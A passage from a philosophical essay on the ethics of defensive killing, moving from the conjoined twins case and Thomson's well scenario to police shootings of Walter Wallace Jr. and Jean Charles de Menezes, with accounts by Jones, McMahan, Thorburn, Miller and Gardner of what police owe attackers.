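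Suppose instead that Mary's heart and lungs were slowly getting stronger. If surgeons separated the twins now, Jodie would live and Mary would die. If they waited six months, Jodie's heart would fail, but by then Mary could survive without her and live a normal life. The choice would be between one life and another, as in the well case.

Ward's comparison with the playground would still permit the operation, since Mary would still be killing Jodie. It would also permit a guard to shoot the falling woman. But Ward limited the ruling to cases in which the person killed could never live independently, even with medical help. That is an odd restriction on self-defence, because the right to stop a murderer doesn't depend on how long he had left to live. Perhaps Ward was just being careful about setting a precedent. If not, Mary's hopeless condition mattered more to his argument than the comparison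 suggests.

His argument about conflicting duties would be much weaker. The doctors would still owe a duty to each twin, but neither death would be the lesser evil, unless it counts against Mary that she is killing Jodie.

Brooke's conditions are harder to apply. The third rules out only disproportionate harm, and one death is not obviously disproportionate to another, so on a literal reading the operation might still be lawful. But Mary would no longer be designated for death, so Brooke would need another answer to Lord Coleridge. He could say that, like the man on the ladder, she had picked herself out by being in the way. But that man was blocking dozens of people, while Mary would be endangering only one.

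Walker could still say that the surgeons' purpose was to save Jodie. But he also relied on the claims that Mary was bound to die soon and that continued life would do her no good, and neither would be true any longer. A good purpose can't be enough on its own, because someone who blows up a crowded building to put out a fire next door may sincerely not want to hurt anybody.

So if Mary could have lived, only the argument that the other two judges rejected would clearly have permitted the operation.

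### Whose heart was it?

Another defense of the operation is that Jodie had a right to her own heart. Thomson made a similar argument about pregnancy in her 1971 article *A Defense of Abortion*. She imagined a woman trapped in a tiny house with a rapidly growing child, who will soon crush her to death but will survive. Thomson argued that a bystander who says outsiders can't choose between the two lives is not always being impartial. If Jones has taken Smith's coat, and each of them will freeze without it, a person who refuses to choose between them is ignoring Smith's ownership of the coat. In the same way, a pregnant woman's body belongs to her.

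Thomson accepted that a private person may refuse to use force against Jones, even if justice requires somebody to do so. But that person should say "I will not act" rather than "no one may choose". Someone in authority whose job is to secure people's rights can and should act.

The twins' mother said afterwards that she still thought taking a life was wrong and was upset to have lost the case, but she was glad the judges had made the decision. "It meant we didn't say 'Yes: kill Mary to save Jodie,'" she said, as Brooke recounted. Ward also thought nobody could have criticised the hospital if it had followed the parents' wishes, but that once the court had given permission, the doctors would have a legal duty to operate.

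The official in Thomson's argument enforces a claim that the woman already has, and being an official does not create that claim. The argument therefore applies to the twins only if Jodie had a claim of her own. In one respect her claim was strong, because the heart and lungs that kept Mary alive were Jodie's. Ward said that Mary was living on borrowed time, all of it borrowed from Jodie. But Thomson emphasised that a pregnant woman owns the house she shares with the fetus, unlike two tenants who have rented the same small house by mistake. The twins were a little more like the tenants, because neither had ever had a body to herself and the artery that joined them had always supplied them both.

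If Jodie did have this claim, it might justify separating the twins even if Mary could otherwise have lived. Smith may take back his coat even though Jones will freeze without it, whether or not Jones was already dying of something else.

The man in the well has a claim to his own body too. Suppose the woman will survive only if he breaks her fall. She would then depend on his body as Mary depended on Jodie's heart. He may surely roll out of the way if there is room, and his bodyguard may pull him clear with a rope, even though she will then die on the floor. But his right to withdraw his body from her use does not obviously include a right to destroy hers. The surgeons could not cut off Jodie's support without killing Mary, whereas moving the man and vaporising the woman are separate acts. To justify the shot, the guard would need Thomson's later argument that the woman is about to violate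 the man's right not to be killed. A police officer who shot her to enforce the man's rights would need the same argument, because the officer must also show that she is about to violate one of them.

### Owing care to both people

A bodyguard might argue that the job permits putting the client first. Stephen's original account of necessity gives this some support, because it covered people who acted to save themselves or "others whom he was bound to protect". Brooke's three conditions omit those words, but under Stephen's wording a bodyguard might have a defence that a passer-by lacked. The surgeons could not have used that wording to decide which twin to save, because they were bound to protect both. Ward stressed that they would still owe Mary care until she died, including a duty to spare her pain.

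In MaltaToday's *Saved Gozitan Siamese twin healthy and 'bright' at 10*, the surgeon, Bianchi, said he had done what he "would have done for my own child". But any parent of Jodie would have been Mary's parent too, and the twins' real parents, who saw them as equals, refused the separation. Ward imagined parents at the gates of a concentration camp who could free one of their two children but would lose both if they did not choose. He thought parents who loved both equally would save the stronger one. If he is right, it is because the stronger child has a better chance of living. Even then, the parents would be letting the other child die rather than killing her.

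Suppose that the woman falling down the well and the man at the bottom have both hired the same bodyguard, who is at the top with the ray gun. The guard cannot use loyalty to him to justify shooting her, because the guard owes her the same loyalty. A police officer who owes care to both the attacker and the victim may be in a similar position. The guard would need some other reason to shoot, such as the fact that she is about to kill the man, and a stranger could give that same reason.

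## The police and Walter Wallace Jr., 2020: duties owed to the attacker

The police are supposed to protect everyone in their area, and that can include a person who is threatening them. On 26 October 2020, two Philadelphia officers answered a family's call for help with Walter Wallace Jr., a 27-year-old with a history of mental illness. Within a minute of arriving, they shot and killed him outside his parents' home.

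The family's lawyer, Shaka Johnson, said that they had called for an ambulance but the police arrived first, and that Wallace's wife told the officers he was bipolar. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020) reported that it was the family's third call for help that day. In a recorded call, a woman who said she was Wallace's sister asked for medics and told the dispatcher that he was being violent towards their parents. She also said that no weapons were involved, according to *‘Shoot him’*, an account of the officers' body camera footage by the local public broadcaster WHYY.

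Wallace came out of the house holding a knife. The officers, Sean Matarazzo and Thomas Munz, backed away with their guns drawn and told him 23 times to drop it, while a woman screamed that he was "mental". He walked towards one officer and then the other, and didn't seem to respond to anyone. His mother tried to control him, but he brushed her aside. When a bystander grabbed at him from behind, he darted between two parked cars and moved towards the officers again. They fired 14 shots. WHYY reported that when the officers fired, they were several feet away and he was not rushing at them or raising the knife.

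Neither officer had a Taser. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported that nearly two-thirds of the city's police had none. The city had recently started placing mental health specialists in the police radio room to pick out calls like this one, but no specialist was there that afternoon.

The president of the police union said the officers had followed their training and department policy, according to the Associated Press' *Video, 911 calls released in Walter Wallace police killing*. The family did not want murder charges, because they thought the officers lacked the right training and equipment. But they did sue, and they asked whether racial bias had played a part, since Wallace was Black and both officers were white. A year later the city agreed to pay them $2.5 million, two days after it agreed to give all patrol officers Tasers, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philly to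 pay $2.5 million to Walter Wallace Jr.’s family* (2021). Munz died in a vehicle crash in May 2022, when the Philadelphia District Attorney’s Office said its investigation of the shooting was nearly over, and no charges followed.

On Otsuka's and McMahan's account, Wallace's liability, like Carey's, depends on how responsible he was for the danger he posed, which is hard to tell. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McMahan also thinks that when two people bear some responsibility for a threat and the harm can't be divided, the more responsible one should bear all of it, even if the difference is slight. Wallace could therefore be as liable as a murderer if he understood a little of what he was doing and the officers had done nothing to cause the danger. He was not liable at all if he understood nothing, and the two officers in the street could not have known which was true.

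### How often this happens

Campaign Zero's *U.S. Police Violence in 2025* (2026), which draws mainly on news reports, counted 1,314 people killed by US police in 2025, 5 per cent fewer than in 2024. About one in five, or 260 people, showed signs of mental or behavioural health problems, not including drug or alcohol use. Of these, 231 died after someone had called for help or reported a problem, as Wallace's family did. The totals rise as more cases come to light, and the Prison Policy Initiative, a research organisation, gives an updated count of 264 out of 1,318.

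Many of these people were dangerous, or at least seemed to be. *Mental and behavioral health characteristics among individuals injuriously shot by police* (Ward, Fix and colleagues, 2025) reviewed public reports on 10,615 people whom US police shot and wounded or killed between 2015 and 2020. The reports mentioned mental health symptoms or substance use in 23 per cent of cases. Of this group, 81 per cent had threatened or used violence against others, about half had a gun and a quarter had a knife. The 81 per cent figure may be too high, since news reports often rely on what the police say. People in this group were also more likely to die of their wounds than others whom police shot, even after the researchers adjusted for weapons and other circumstances.

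People with mental illness were seven times as likely as others to die in an encounter with police, according to a 2015 estimate reported in Chicago Policy Review's *Mental Health Crises Significant Factor in Police Shootings*. Later research in a sample of US cities found that people with serious mental illness were 11.6 times as likely as others to experience police use of force and 10.7 times as likely to be injured.

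Much of the gap probably comes from how often people with serious mental illness meet the police. *Responding to crisis*, an article on police attitudes to mental health calls, puts them at about 10 per cent of police encounters. If they are also 20 per cent of deaths, an encounter with one of them is a little more than twice as likely to end in death as an encounter with someone else. The comparison is rough because the two percentages rest on different definitions of mental illness, but it suggests that sending fewer police to these calls could matter as much as changing what officers do when they get there.

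### Four accounts of what police owe

Ben Jones, in *Police Obligations to Aggressors with Mental Illness*, starts from Wallace's death and compares four views of what police owe to "vulnerable aggressors with diminished culpability". These are attackers with a condition beyond their control, such as youth, mental illness or intellectual disability, that makes them much less to blame for attacking and more exposed to harm, including from the police.

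The traditional account is close to Thomson's view and to American law, including the rule that applied to the officers who shot Carey. It gives such people no extra protection, which spares officers from having to diagnose anyone in a few seconds. Jones replies that officers often know enough already, for example when a dispatcher has sent them to a mental health crisis, and that the law could require more of them only when they do. Jones's main objection is that fairness requires a society, other things being equal, to give priority to people who are worse off when it distributes benefits. Protection from police violence is one such benefit, and people with mental illness have less of it than others.

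Thomson could accept all of this as a reason to train officers differently and still say that a necessary shot does not wrong the attacker, because how a city should distribute protection is a separate question from whether a particular person has a right not to be shot.

On the culpability account, whose defenders include the legal theorists Kimberly Kessler Ferzan and Larry Alexander, only blameworthy attackers are liable to defensive force, meaning that they lose their right against it. This is stricter than McMahan's account, on which a careful motorist can be liable without being to blame. It protects a wholly innocent attacker, unless killing that person would save several others and so be the lesser evil. But Jones points out that mental illness usually reduces blame without removing it. Alexander says that culpable attackers who threaten great harm are liable "no matter how low their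 level of culpability", so an attacker who is only slightly to blame gets no more protection than a hired killer.

The vulnerability account comes from McMahan's discussion of child soldiers in *Killing in War* (2009). He argued that soldiers fighting for a just cause may have to show restraint against children, even at greater risk to themselves, if they can do so without seriously compromising their aims. He suspected that troops would respect a commander who ordered them to take extra risks to capture or drive back child soldiers instead of killing them. He favored restraint partly because the children bear less responsibility, but he put special weight on how little chance of life they had had and how badly others had already treated them.

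Jones doubts that vulnerability makes anyone less liable, and uses two cases to separate vulnerability from culpability. In the first, a young child in a safe and caring society finds a deadly weapon and threatens people with it. Defenders seem to owe this child as much restraint as they owe a child soldier, who is much more vulnerable. In the second, a fully culpable adult belongs to a group that suffers more than its share of violence. If vulnerability reduced liability, his innocent victim would have to take greater risks to spare him than to spare an equally culpable attacker from a safer background. It is unfair to put that burden on the victim when the state ought to correct the injustice.

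Jones's own proposal, the fusion account, treats culpability and vulnerability separately. An attacker's liability falls as culpability falls, but vulnerability does not affect it. Instead, institutions should put the most vulnerable people first when they write policies, train officers and buy equipment. For instance, a police department with only one team skilled at ending crises without shooting should send it to people like Wallace before other armed suspects.

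### Morally weighted harm

Quong had already raised a difficulty for any view on which liability comes in degrees. Suppose that a barely culpable attacker will certainly kill an innocent victim unless the victim kills the attacker first. If the victim may do so, the attacker seems just as liable as a murderer. If the attacker is liable only to a lesser harm, such as a broken arm, the victim has to die, because a broken arm would not stop the attack.

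Jones answers that an attacker can also be less liable by being liable to deadly force in fewer situations. In Quong's example, everyone knows that only killing will stop the attacker. Real officers are usually unsure what will work, and Jones thinks reduced culpability matters most in those cases.

To explain how, Jones borrows an account of necessity from Lazar in place of the usual one, on which an officer may choose the most effective proportionate option, however small its advantage. Suppose deadly force has a 95 per cent chance of stopping an attacker, and de-escalation, such as talking and keeping a distance, has a 94 per cent chance. On the usual account, the officer may shoot. Jones thinks this is clearly wrong, and that the officer should accept the small extra risk.

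On Lazar's account, force is necessary only if it minimises *morally weighted harm*. To compare options, an officer considers how likely each harm is, how bad it would be and how strong a claim the person at risk has not to suffer it. Killing an attacker who is only partly to blame therefore counts as a greater morally weighted harm than killing one who is fully to blame.

Suppose an innocent officer's death counts as 1, the officer will certainly die if nothing stops the attacker, and shooting will certainly kill the attacker. In Jones's example, shooting improves the officer's chance of survival by one percentage point, which reduces the expected harm to the officer by 0.01. Shooting therefore minimises weighted harm only if the attacker's death counts for less than a hundredth of the officer's, which is a very steep discount even for a murderer. The example is a good argument against the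 usual account of necessity, but it doesn't show that culpability matters, because the officer should probably hold fire whoever the attacker is.

Culpability makes a difference when shooting has a larger advantage. Suppose an attacker's death counts as 0.2 if the attacker is fully culpable, 0.5 if partly culpable and 1 if not culpable at all:

| Chance of stopping the attack by shooting and by de-escalation | Fully culpable attacker | Partly culpable attacker | Attacker with no culpability |
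|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 94% | May not shoot | May not shoot | May not shoot |
| 95% and 65% | May shoot | May not shoot | May not shoot |
| 95% and 5% | May shoot | May shoot | May not shoot |

The last column shows why it is hard to justify killing a nonresponsible threat by this method. Shooting can save at most one life here, and it takes a life that counts just as much. If killing is also worse than failing to prevent a death, the case for shooting is weaker still. So if the attacker is wholly innocent, the method leads to McMahan's conclusion, unless the officer may give extra weight to the life at risk. Jones deliberately leaves this open. On his view, someone who must either kill an innocent attacker or die may be justified, permitted or only excused, but nobody should blame or punish them.

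The view permits considerable force against partly culpable attackers. In Jones's clearest example, a mentally ill person pulls a gun on a nearby officer, who may shoot because tackling the person would probably fail. Jones also thinks the case for shooting is generally stronger when a civilian rather than an officer is in danger.

Wallace had a knife, which is much less likely to kill an officer. Jones cites FBI figures showing that knife attacks killed only four US officers between 2012 and 2021. Ward and colleagues counted 618 people with knives whom police shot over six years, in encounters involving mental health or substance use alone. Officers' quickness to shoot might explain why so few of them die, but Jones points out that British officers also rarely die in knife attacks, although their training doesn't rely on guns. In 2011, British officers surrounded a large, mentally ill man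 with a machete and kept their distance until colleagues with shields came and helped disarm him. The death figures leave out officers who survived serious wounds. But Jones can accept that knives are dangerous and still conclude that other tactics had a real chance of working and that shooting Wallace was probably unnecessary.

A defender of the officers could say they were also protecting Wallace's mother, since she had run into the street. Jones rejects this because Wallace's mother took the risk to save her son and would never have wanted it to count as a reason to kill him. She said she had begged the officers not to shoot (Hutchinson 2020, *'They didn't give a damn'*). Parry's point that a refused benefit can't help justify harming the innocent supports Jones, though Wallace's mother could not refuse on behalf of the officers or the neighbours.

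Sometimes officers have no alternative to shooting. In Baltimore in June 2025, police met Pytorcarcha Brooks, a 70-year-old woman with a knife, during a welfare check at her home. An officer's Taser had no effect on her, and as he tried to retreat he tripped over furniture and fell. She came towards him with the knife and a second officer shot her, according to the Maryland Office of the Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Announces that No Charges Will Be Filed*. Jones's view would probably have permitted the shot at that moment, but this doesn't settle whether the officers could have avoided reaching it.

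### Does the job narrow self-defence?

Jones's account of liability applies to anyone facing an attacker, though he adds that police have stricter obligations than civilians. *When may police kill in self-defence?* (2019), a Virginia Tech thesis, gives three arguments that on-duty officers may kill in self-defence in fewer circumstances than civilians.

One argument is that police have a special obligation to protect others, even at some risk to themselves, so an officer must tolerate more danger than a civilian before harming someone defensively. A bodyguard has a similar duty to take a bullet, but owes it to the client, not to the attacker. Likewise, an officer's duty to take risks for victims does not obviously include taking risks for the person with the knife.

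The thesis's next reason fills this gap: police have undertaken to protect the public, including attackers, and it is worse to harm someone you have a duty to protect. Officers must therefore give extra weight to the possibility that the person in front of them is innocent or not responsible. This fits Wallace's case well, because his family had asked for help for him as well as for his parents.

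Such a duty could change the conclusion in the earlier example of a man with a knife who was 60 per cent likely to be responsible. There, a contract to protect the client made the reasons for shooting outweigh the reasons against, by 9 to 8. A police officer might have an equally strong duty to the potential victim, but also has a duty to the man with the knife. If this second duty adds 5 to the wrong of killing him when he is not responsible, the reasons against shooting outweigh the reasons for it, by 10 to 9, and the officer may not shoot. The added weight would be greater if the legal philosopher John Gardner is right that a killing by the police is a more serious wrong than a killing by a private person.

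The remaining reason is that the right of self-defence derives from a right to protect oneself, which police officers have partly given up by taking on their obligations. How much this matters depends on why killing in self-defence is permissible. If it rests on a permission to favour one's own life, as Quong thinks it does against innocent attackers, someone who has agreed to favour their own life less may kill in fewer cases. But if the attacker is liable, killing is permissible because the attacker has lost the right not to be killed, and the officer's agreement would not restore that right. The officer might still have a duty not to shoot, but would owe it to the public or the police service, not to the attacker.

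Most people already accept that they should take risks for some attackers. Jones describes the death of Adrean Stephenson, a frail, suicidal woman of 63 who pointed a fillet knife at two Florida deputies in 2020. One deputy's Taser failed, and the other shot her after less than a minute of trying anything else. Jones asks whether the deputy would have fired so quickly if Stephenson had been a close relative. The deputy probably would not have, but people owe their relatives more than they owe strangers, so the comparison works only if the job also creates a tie between deputies and the public. On the thesis's argument, undertaking to protect the public creates such a tie, though it is surely weaker than the tie between a son and his mother.

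These duties have limits, since the thesis argues only for an "elevated level of risk". An officer who has time and space to step back from a knife is in a very different position from one already pinned against a wall.

### When police have to act

Police officers may be required by their job to shoot in some cases, as well as to hold back in others. On Thomson's view, a stranger may choose whether to shoot the falling woman, but a police officer at the top of the well might not have that choice. Fabre argued in "Mandatory Rescue Killings" (2007) that killing an attacker to save a victim can be a duty, not merely permissible. Such a duty seems especially strong for people whose job is to protect others.

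Ford (2022) argues in *Restraining Police Use of Lethal Force and the Moral Problem of Militarization* that we should expect the police to show more restraint than an ordinary person towards someone with a knife, but that they can't walk away from danger as an ordinary person sometimes may. Ford imagines a lone officer who stops a bomber on a country road, a day's ride from her target. She flees on her motorbike, and the officer has reason to think that nobody else will stop her. Ford thinks it would be negligent to let her go.

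Because the bomber is liable, the example does not show that police may have to kill someone who isn't. An officer's duty to protect, like a bodyguard's contract, can't make a forbidden killing permissible. If Thomson is right, an officer who sees a psychotic man about to stab a child, and can stop him only by shooting, may shoot and probably must. If Otsuka and McMahan are right, and the man bears no responsibility, the officer must normally let the child die. Many people will find that even harder to accept than the claim that a victim must let himself be killed, because protecting the child is the officer's job.

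We could soften the conclusion by saying that the officer would act wrongly but have an excuse. Alexander thinks that people who kill an innocent attacker to save themselves are excused, but that third parties are not. Applied to the police, this view oddly excuses an officer who shoots a psychotic man to save his own life but not one who shoots the same man to save a child. If anything, we would expect the opposite, since officers agree to take risks and the child does not.

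Jones notes that Alexander might not apply this restriction to police, because they have a duty to prevent harm. But it is hard to see how a duty could produce an excuse. An excused shot is still wrong, and Ford argues that it is incoherent to demand that officers act wrongly as part of their normal duties. A state that trains its officers to shoot in these situations needs to claim that the shooting is justified.

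### Danger the police helped to create

Whether a shot was necessary can depend on how much of the encounter one considers. *Police-Generated Killings* (Jones 2022) discusses cases in which bad tactics make deadly force necessary or make it look necessary. In 2014 a Cleveland officer with his gun drawn confronted twelve-year-old Tamir Rice at close range. The officer thought that Rice was reaching for a weapon, which turned out to be a toy, and shot him. Rice had posed no immediate threat, and an officer who had stopped farther away would have had time to find that out, though the shot might seem reasonable to someone who considers only the last second. Jones compares such officers to a person who starts a fight and then claims self-defence, and argues that they should face legal sanctions.

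American courts used to disagree about whether to consider the earlier decisions. In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the US Supreme Court ruled on a traffic stop near Houston in which the driver, Ashtian Barnes, began to pull away. The officer, Roberto Felix, jumped onto the sill of the moving car and shot him about two seconds later. The lower courts had looked only at the moment of danger, when Felix was clinging to the car. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that approach and told them to consider everything relevant that led up to the shooting. It did not decide whether an officer's part in creating the danger can make the force unreasonable.

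There is a good moral reason to count an officer's earlier choices. Haeg argued in 2025 that a defender's past choices matter more when the attacker is not culpable. If an officer carelessly walks up to a robber, who then pulls a knife, both have contributed to the danger, but the robber is far more to blame. If the officer instead walks up to a man in a psychotic episode, who panics and pulls a knife, the officer may be the only one morally responsible for the danger. On McMahan's principle that the more responsible party should bear a harm that cannot be divided, the officer would then have a weaker claim to be spared than the man with the knife.

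That doesn't mean an officer must let himself be killed because of a tactical mistake, especially if the mistake was small or anyone might have made it. It also gives no reason to abandon a passer-by whom the man attacks, because the passer-by had no part in the mistake. But it does give officers a strong reason not to force a confrontation. In 2008 two San Francisco officers entered the room of Teresa Sheehan, who lived in a group home for people with mental illness. She threatened them with a knife, and they retreated. Nobody else was in the room and more officers were on their way, but the two went back in before help arrived and shot her several times. In 2015 the Supreme Court protected them from being sued, because no clearly established law had forbidden what they did.

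Munz and Matarazzo are harder to criticise on these grounds. They did not corner Wallace, and they backed away from him at first. The city made many of the choices that left them with only their guns, including its failure to buy enough Tasers or to staff the radio room. Jones thinks poor training and equipment reduce officers' blame but do not remove it, since even badly equipped officers can often retreat farther and wait longer. If the shooting was unnecessary, it wronged Wallace, however the blame is divided.

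### Sending someone else, or training officers differently

The most common reform in the United States is crisis intervention training, which teaches officers about mental illness and de-escalation. Jones reports that research has found little evidence that it reduces deaths or injuries. The two deputies who confronted Stephenson had 120 hours of this training between them. Jones suspects that officers often learn it alongside the "21-foot rule", under which they should shoot anyone with a knife or club who comes within that distance.

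The evidence is better for ICAT, a course that teaches officers to use distance, cover and time with people in crisis who don't have guns. Robin Engel and colleagues (2022) studied it in Louisville, Kentucky, where groups of officers took the course at different times, and compared trained officers with those still waiting. Use-of-force incidents fell by about 28 per cent, and injuries to civilians and officers also fell. Most of that force was not deadly, so the result does not show how many lives the course would save. New Jersey has required ICAT for every officer since 2021, according to Kiowa County Press' *Fatal police violence may have declined for the first time in years*. In 2025 the state had the second-lowest rate of police killings in the country, 48 per cent below its average for the previous twelve years, though other things may explain the fall.

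Cities can also send someone other than the police. Denver's STAR programme sends a mental health clinician and a paramedic to some emergency calls. Thomas Dee and James Pyne (2022) compared the parts of the city that had the service in its first six months with those that did not, before and after it began. Reports of the minor crimes it targeted fell by about a third, with no sign of a rise in violent crime. But the teams took calls that seemed to involve no weapons or violence, so we can learn little from the study about people like Wallace. CAHOOTS, a similar programme in Eugene, Oregon, also left the police to lead when a person in crisis was violent or armed.

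Ward and colleagues found that a clinician or other civilian responder was present at only 1 per cent of the police shootings that involved mental health or substance use. That might mean that clinicians prevent shootings, or only that cities hardly ever send them to dangerous calls. Wallace's sister had said he was violent but unarmed, and under rules like Eugene's, her call would still have gone to the police.

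Philadelphia's police commissioner promised more training for officers and dispatchers, as well as teams that would pair police with mental health professionals. Six months after the shooting, Billy Penn, a local news site, reported that about 3,100 officers had taken a week-long crisis course, but only four had enrolled in a new two-week one.

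## The shooting of Jean Charles de Menezes, 2005: whether public office widens the permission to kill

On 22 July 2005, two police officers in London shot dead Jean Charles de Menezes, a 27-year-old Brazilian electrician on his way to work, because they mistook him for a suicide bomber. He was no danger to anyone. Wallace had at least been holding a knife, but nothing de Menezes did could justify killing him. Any justification would have to come from the evidence the officers had or from their office as police.

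Four suicide bombers had killed 52 people on London's transport network on 7 July. Two weeks later, other men tried to bomb three underground trains and a bus, but their bombs failed to explode properly. A gym card in an abandoned rucksack led the police to a block of flats in south London, where they hoped to find a suspect, Hussain Osman. De Menezes lived in another flat that used the same street door.

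The plan was for surveillance officers to watch the door and for armed officers to stop anyone who came out, once that person was a safe distance from the building. But the armed team had not arrived when de Menezes left at about half past nine. Surveillance officers followed him as he took a bus to Brixton, found the underground station there closed, and got back on the bus to Stockwell. None of them had positively identified him as Osman, but their commanders and the armed officers came to believe that someone had. The armed team reached Stockwell after he had gone down to the platform, and ran after him. In the carriage a surveillance officer pinned his arms to his sides, and two armed officers shot him seven times in the head and once in the shoulder.

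The IPCC, then the police complaints watchdog, published its investigation report, *Stockwell One*, in November 2007. According to MayorWatch's *IPCC de Menezes report published*, the investigators blamed a series of avoidable errors and found it "inexplicable" that officers had let a suspected suicide bomber board a bus. They also found that somebody had altered the surveillance log, but could not establish who.

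Prosecutors decided in July 2006 not to charge any individual because they saw no realistic prospect of a conviction. The High Court rejected a challenge to that decision in December 2006, according to the human rights news site EachOther. Prosecutors did charge the Metropolitan Police as an organisation, under the health and safety law that requires employers to protect the public from risks. A jury convicted the force in November 2007, and the judge fined it £175,000.

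At the 2008 inquest, the coroner did not let the jury consider a verdict of unlawful killing. The jurors chose an open verdict over lawful killing by eight votes to two. They did not accept that an officer had shouted "armed police" before firing, or that de Menezes had moved towards him.

In January 2008, before the inquest began, de Menezes's cousin, Patricia Armani Da Silva, had complained to the European Court of Human Rights about the failure to prosecute anyone. In *Armani da Silva v. the UK* (2016), the court decided by 13 votes to four that the United Kingdom had not violated its duty to investigate the death properly. It did not rule on whether the killing was lawful.

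### A threat that did not exist

De Menezes only appeared to be a threat, so Thomson, Otsuka and McMahan would reach the same verdict about him, though they disagree about the falling woman. He was not about to kill anyone, so Thomson would not think him liable, and Otsuka and McMahan could not hold him responsible for a threat that did not exist. Killing him was not the lesser evil either, since it saved nobody. Given all the facts, shooting him was impermissible.

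Someone who walks through a station wearing a fake bomb might bear some responsibility for what follows. Early reports that de Menezes wore a bulky jacket and jumped over the ticket barrier suggested he had done something similar. In fact he wore a light denim jacket, went through the barrier with his travel card and picked up a free newspaper. He ran at the end, as people do when a train is at the platform.

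De Menezes posed no threat, so his case is a cleaner test of public office than the well case. If a police officer shoots the falling woman, the shot might be permissible because she is liable or because the man has a right to defend himself. Neither explanation applies at Stockwell. The officers may still have had good evidence that de Menezes was a bomber, which might make the shot subjectively permissible. But a passenger with a gun and the same evidence would have had the same permission. Public office therefore widens the permission to kill only if it gives officers a justification beyond their evidence.

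### Officials as people with a power to decide

In *Justifications, Powers, and Authority*, the legal theorist Thorburn (2008) argues that criminal lawyers misunderstand what a justification is. They usually assume that an act is justified if the reasons for it were good enough. But suppose the police search a house without asking a magistrate for a warrant, which the magistrate would certainly have granted. However good the reasons for the search were, the law does not generally treat it as justified, because the person with the power to allow it never did.

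Thorburn thinks that every justification in criminal law works in this way, including self-defence:

1. The law forbids everyone to do certain things, such as killing, hitting people or entering their homes.
2. It gives some people the power to decide, in particular circumstances and for limited purposes, that one of these acts is justified.
3. If such a person acts within that power, for the right kind of reason and on reasonable beliefs, the act is justified.
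4. A court should therefore not ask what it would have decided itself with all the facts in front of it. It should ask whether the original decision was a valid one.

Judges already treat many official decisions like this. When someone challenges a government agency's decision, the court mostly considers how the agency reached it rather than whether it was wise. Thorburn thinks it would be absurd to condemn an officer's decision because of facts that emerged only at trial.

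On this view, if the officers at Stockwell reasonably believed de Menezes was about to set off a bomb, the law should treat the shooting as justified rather than merely excused. It also matters who decided to shoot. In a police force, senior officers usually make such decisions and junior officers carry them out, though Thorburn allows junior officers to decide when there is no time to ask. The commander had ordered the armed team to stop de Menezes, but it is doubtful that anyone had ordered the special tactics for suicide bombers, which include shooting at the head. The decision to kill may therefore have been the two officers' own.

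Thorburn's account also covers private bodyguards. If no official is available in an emergency, an ordinary person may make the decision as a temporary stand-in for one, and Thorburn notes that many of these stand-ins are private security staff. A bodyguard who shoots an assassin therefore briefly exercises a public power. But if a police officer is standing beside the bodyguard and has time to act, the decision belongs to the officer.

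A bodyguard who gains this power also takes on a duty to be fair. Thorburn compares officials to trustees, who have to be fair to everyone whose interests they control. One example is an American case from 1842, in which sailors had thrown passengers out of an overloaded lifeboat. The court thought that when someone has to be sacrificed, the fair method is to draw lots. A bodyguard acting as a stand-in official at the top of the well could hardly prefer the man because he is a paying client. If the woman is not liable, the bodyguard might have to toss a coin, as Davis suggested a stranger might.

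The power to decide whether the conditions for killing are met also differs from the power to change those conditions. An officer may have to judge in a second whether a man is reaching for a detonator, but that does not entitle the officer to decide that innocent people may be killed to save one other person if the law or morality forbids it. Thorburn's account covers who decides about the falling woman, but not what they should decide.

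A legally valid decision can still wrong someone. Thorburn accepts that a magistrate may be legally bound to grant a warrant while thinking the search morally unjustifiable. Suppose a friend of de Menezes had been sitting opposite him and had seen the gun come up. If the officers' decision had settled what they were permitted to do to him, the friend would have been obliged not to interfere. Yet it is hard to believe that she would have wronged anyone by knocking the gun aside. The law has good reasons to discourage people from grabbing at police weapons, since bystanders usually know less than the police do. But those reasons support a general rule and do not show that de Menezes had lost his right to be left alone.

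### Two accounts of police killing as a special case

Some philosophers think that police killing needs its own justification but don't share Thorburn's view that ordinary self-defence is a borrowed public power. In *Shooting to Kill* (2016), Seumas Miller accepts that police officers, like anyone else, may kill in self-defence or in defence of others. But he argues that the purpose of their institution sometimes gives them a further duty to use lethal force to uphold the law. Suppose an armed robber will hurt nobody unless someone tries to arrest him. Other people can leave him alone and would have no good reason to shoot him, but the police have to try to arrest him and may need to use force when he resists.

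If Miller is right, public office widens the permission to kill, but only against offenders. It gives officers no extra reason to shoot a man catching a train, or a woman whom the wind has blown down a well. A psychotic attacker is a harder case, since he may be breaking the law without being responsible for it. But an officer who shoots him usually does so to protect someone, and other people have that reason too.

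Ford, who gave the earlier example of a bomber on a country road, also denies that police killing is simply self-defence by people in uniform. Ford thinks the police owe more restraint than other people, and more willingness to face danger, because the state claims a monopoly on the use of force. Police killing is therefore morally exceptional for Ford, but mainly because the job demands more of officers.

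### Being killed by one's protector

John Gardner (2012) goes further in this direction. *Criminals in Uniform* defends the constitutional lawyer A. V. Dicey's view that English officials answer to the ordinary courts under the same law as everybody else. Police officers have some additional legal permissions, for example to enter land or detain people. But an officer accused of a crime has to plead such a permission as a defence, just as a bailiff or a gas company's employee would.

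Thorburn objected that this makes a police officer little more than a person paid to do what anyone may do, so that nothing important would be lost if private firms took over policing. Gardner strongly opposes privatising the police, but believes Dicey's view is compatible with his opposition. He thinks being a police officer makes a moral difference because it brings extra duties.

Everybody has a duty not to kill, and the police also have a duty to protect people from being killed. An officer who arrives too late to stop a murder has failed in that second duty, but an officer who kills someone has done the opposite of what it requires. Gardner calls this an "inversion" of the duty and compares it to being killed by one's mother or husband. An officer who kills therefore needs a more compelling justification or excuse than a stranger would for the same killing. A police chief could not remove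 the duty to protect by leaving it out of officers' contracts, because it comes from the purpose of having a police force.

The police are also supposed to be the last people one can turn to when other protectors fail. Gardner thought that the officers at Stockwell had followed their guidelines more or less correctly, and that this made the killing worse. A person attacked by a rogue officer can at least hope that other officers will help, but de Menezes faced an organised operation. The philosopher O'Neill (2007), in *Policing and its consequences*, was likewise disturbed that the people who killed him represented a democratic state.

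Many people will object that the officers killed de Menezes while doing their duty to protect everyone else on the train. Gardner replies that a person can do one duty and breach another in the same act. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a mother at Auschwitz faces a choice like the one Ward imagined: she must give up one of her two children or lose both. She is justified in choosing, which is the only way to protect either child. But she still breaches her duty to protect the other, and takes part in that child's killing.

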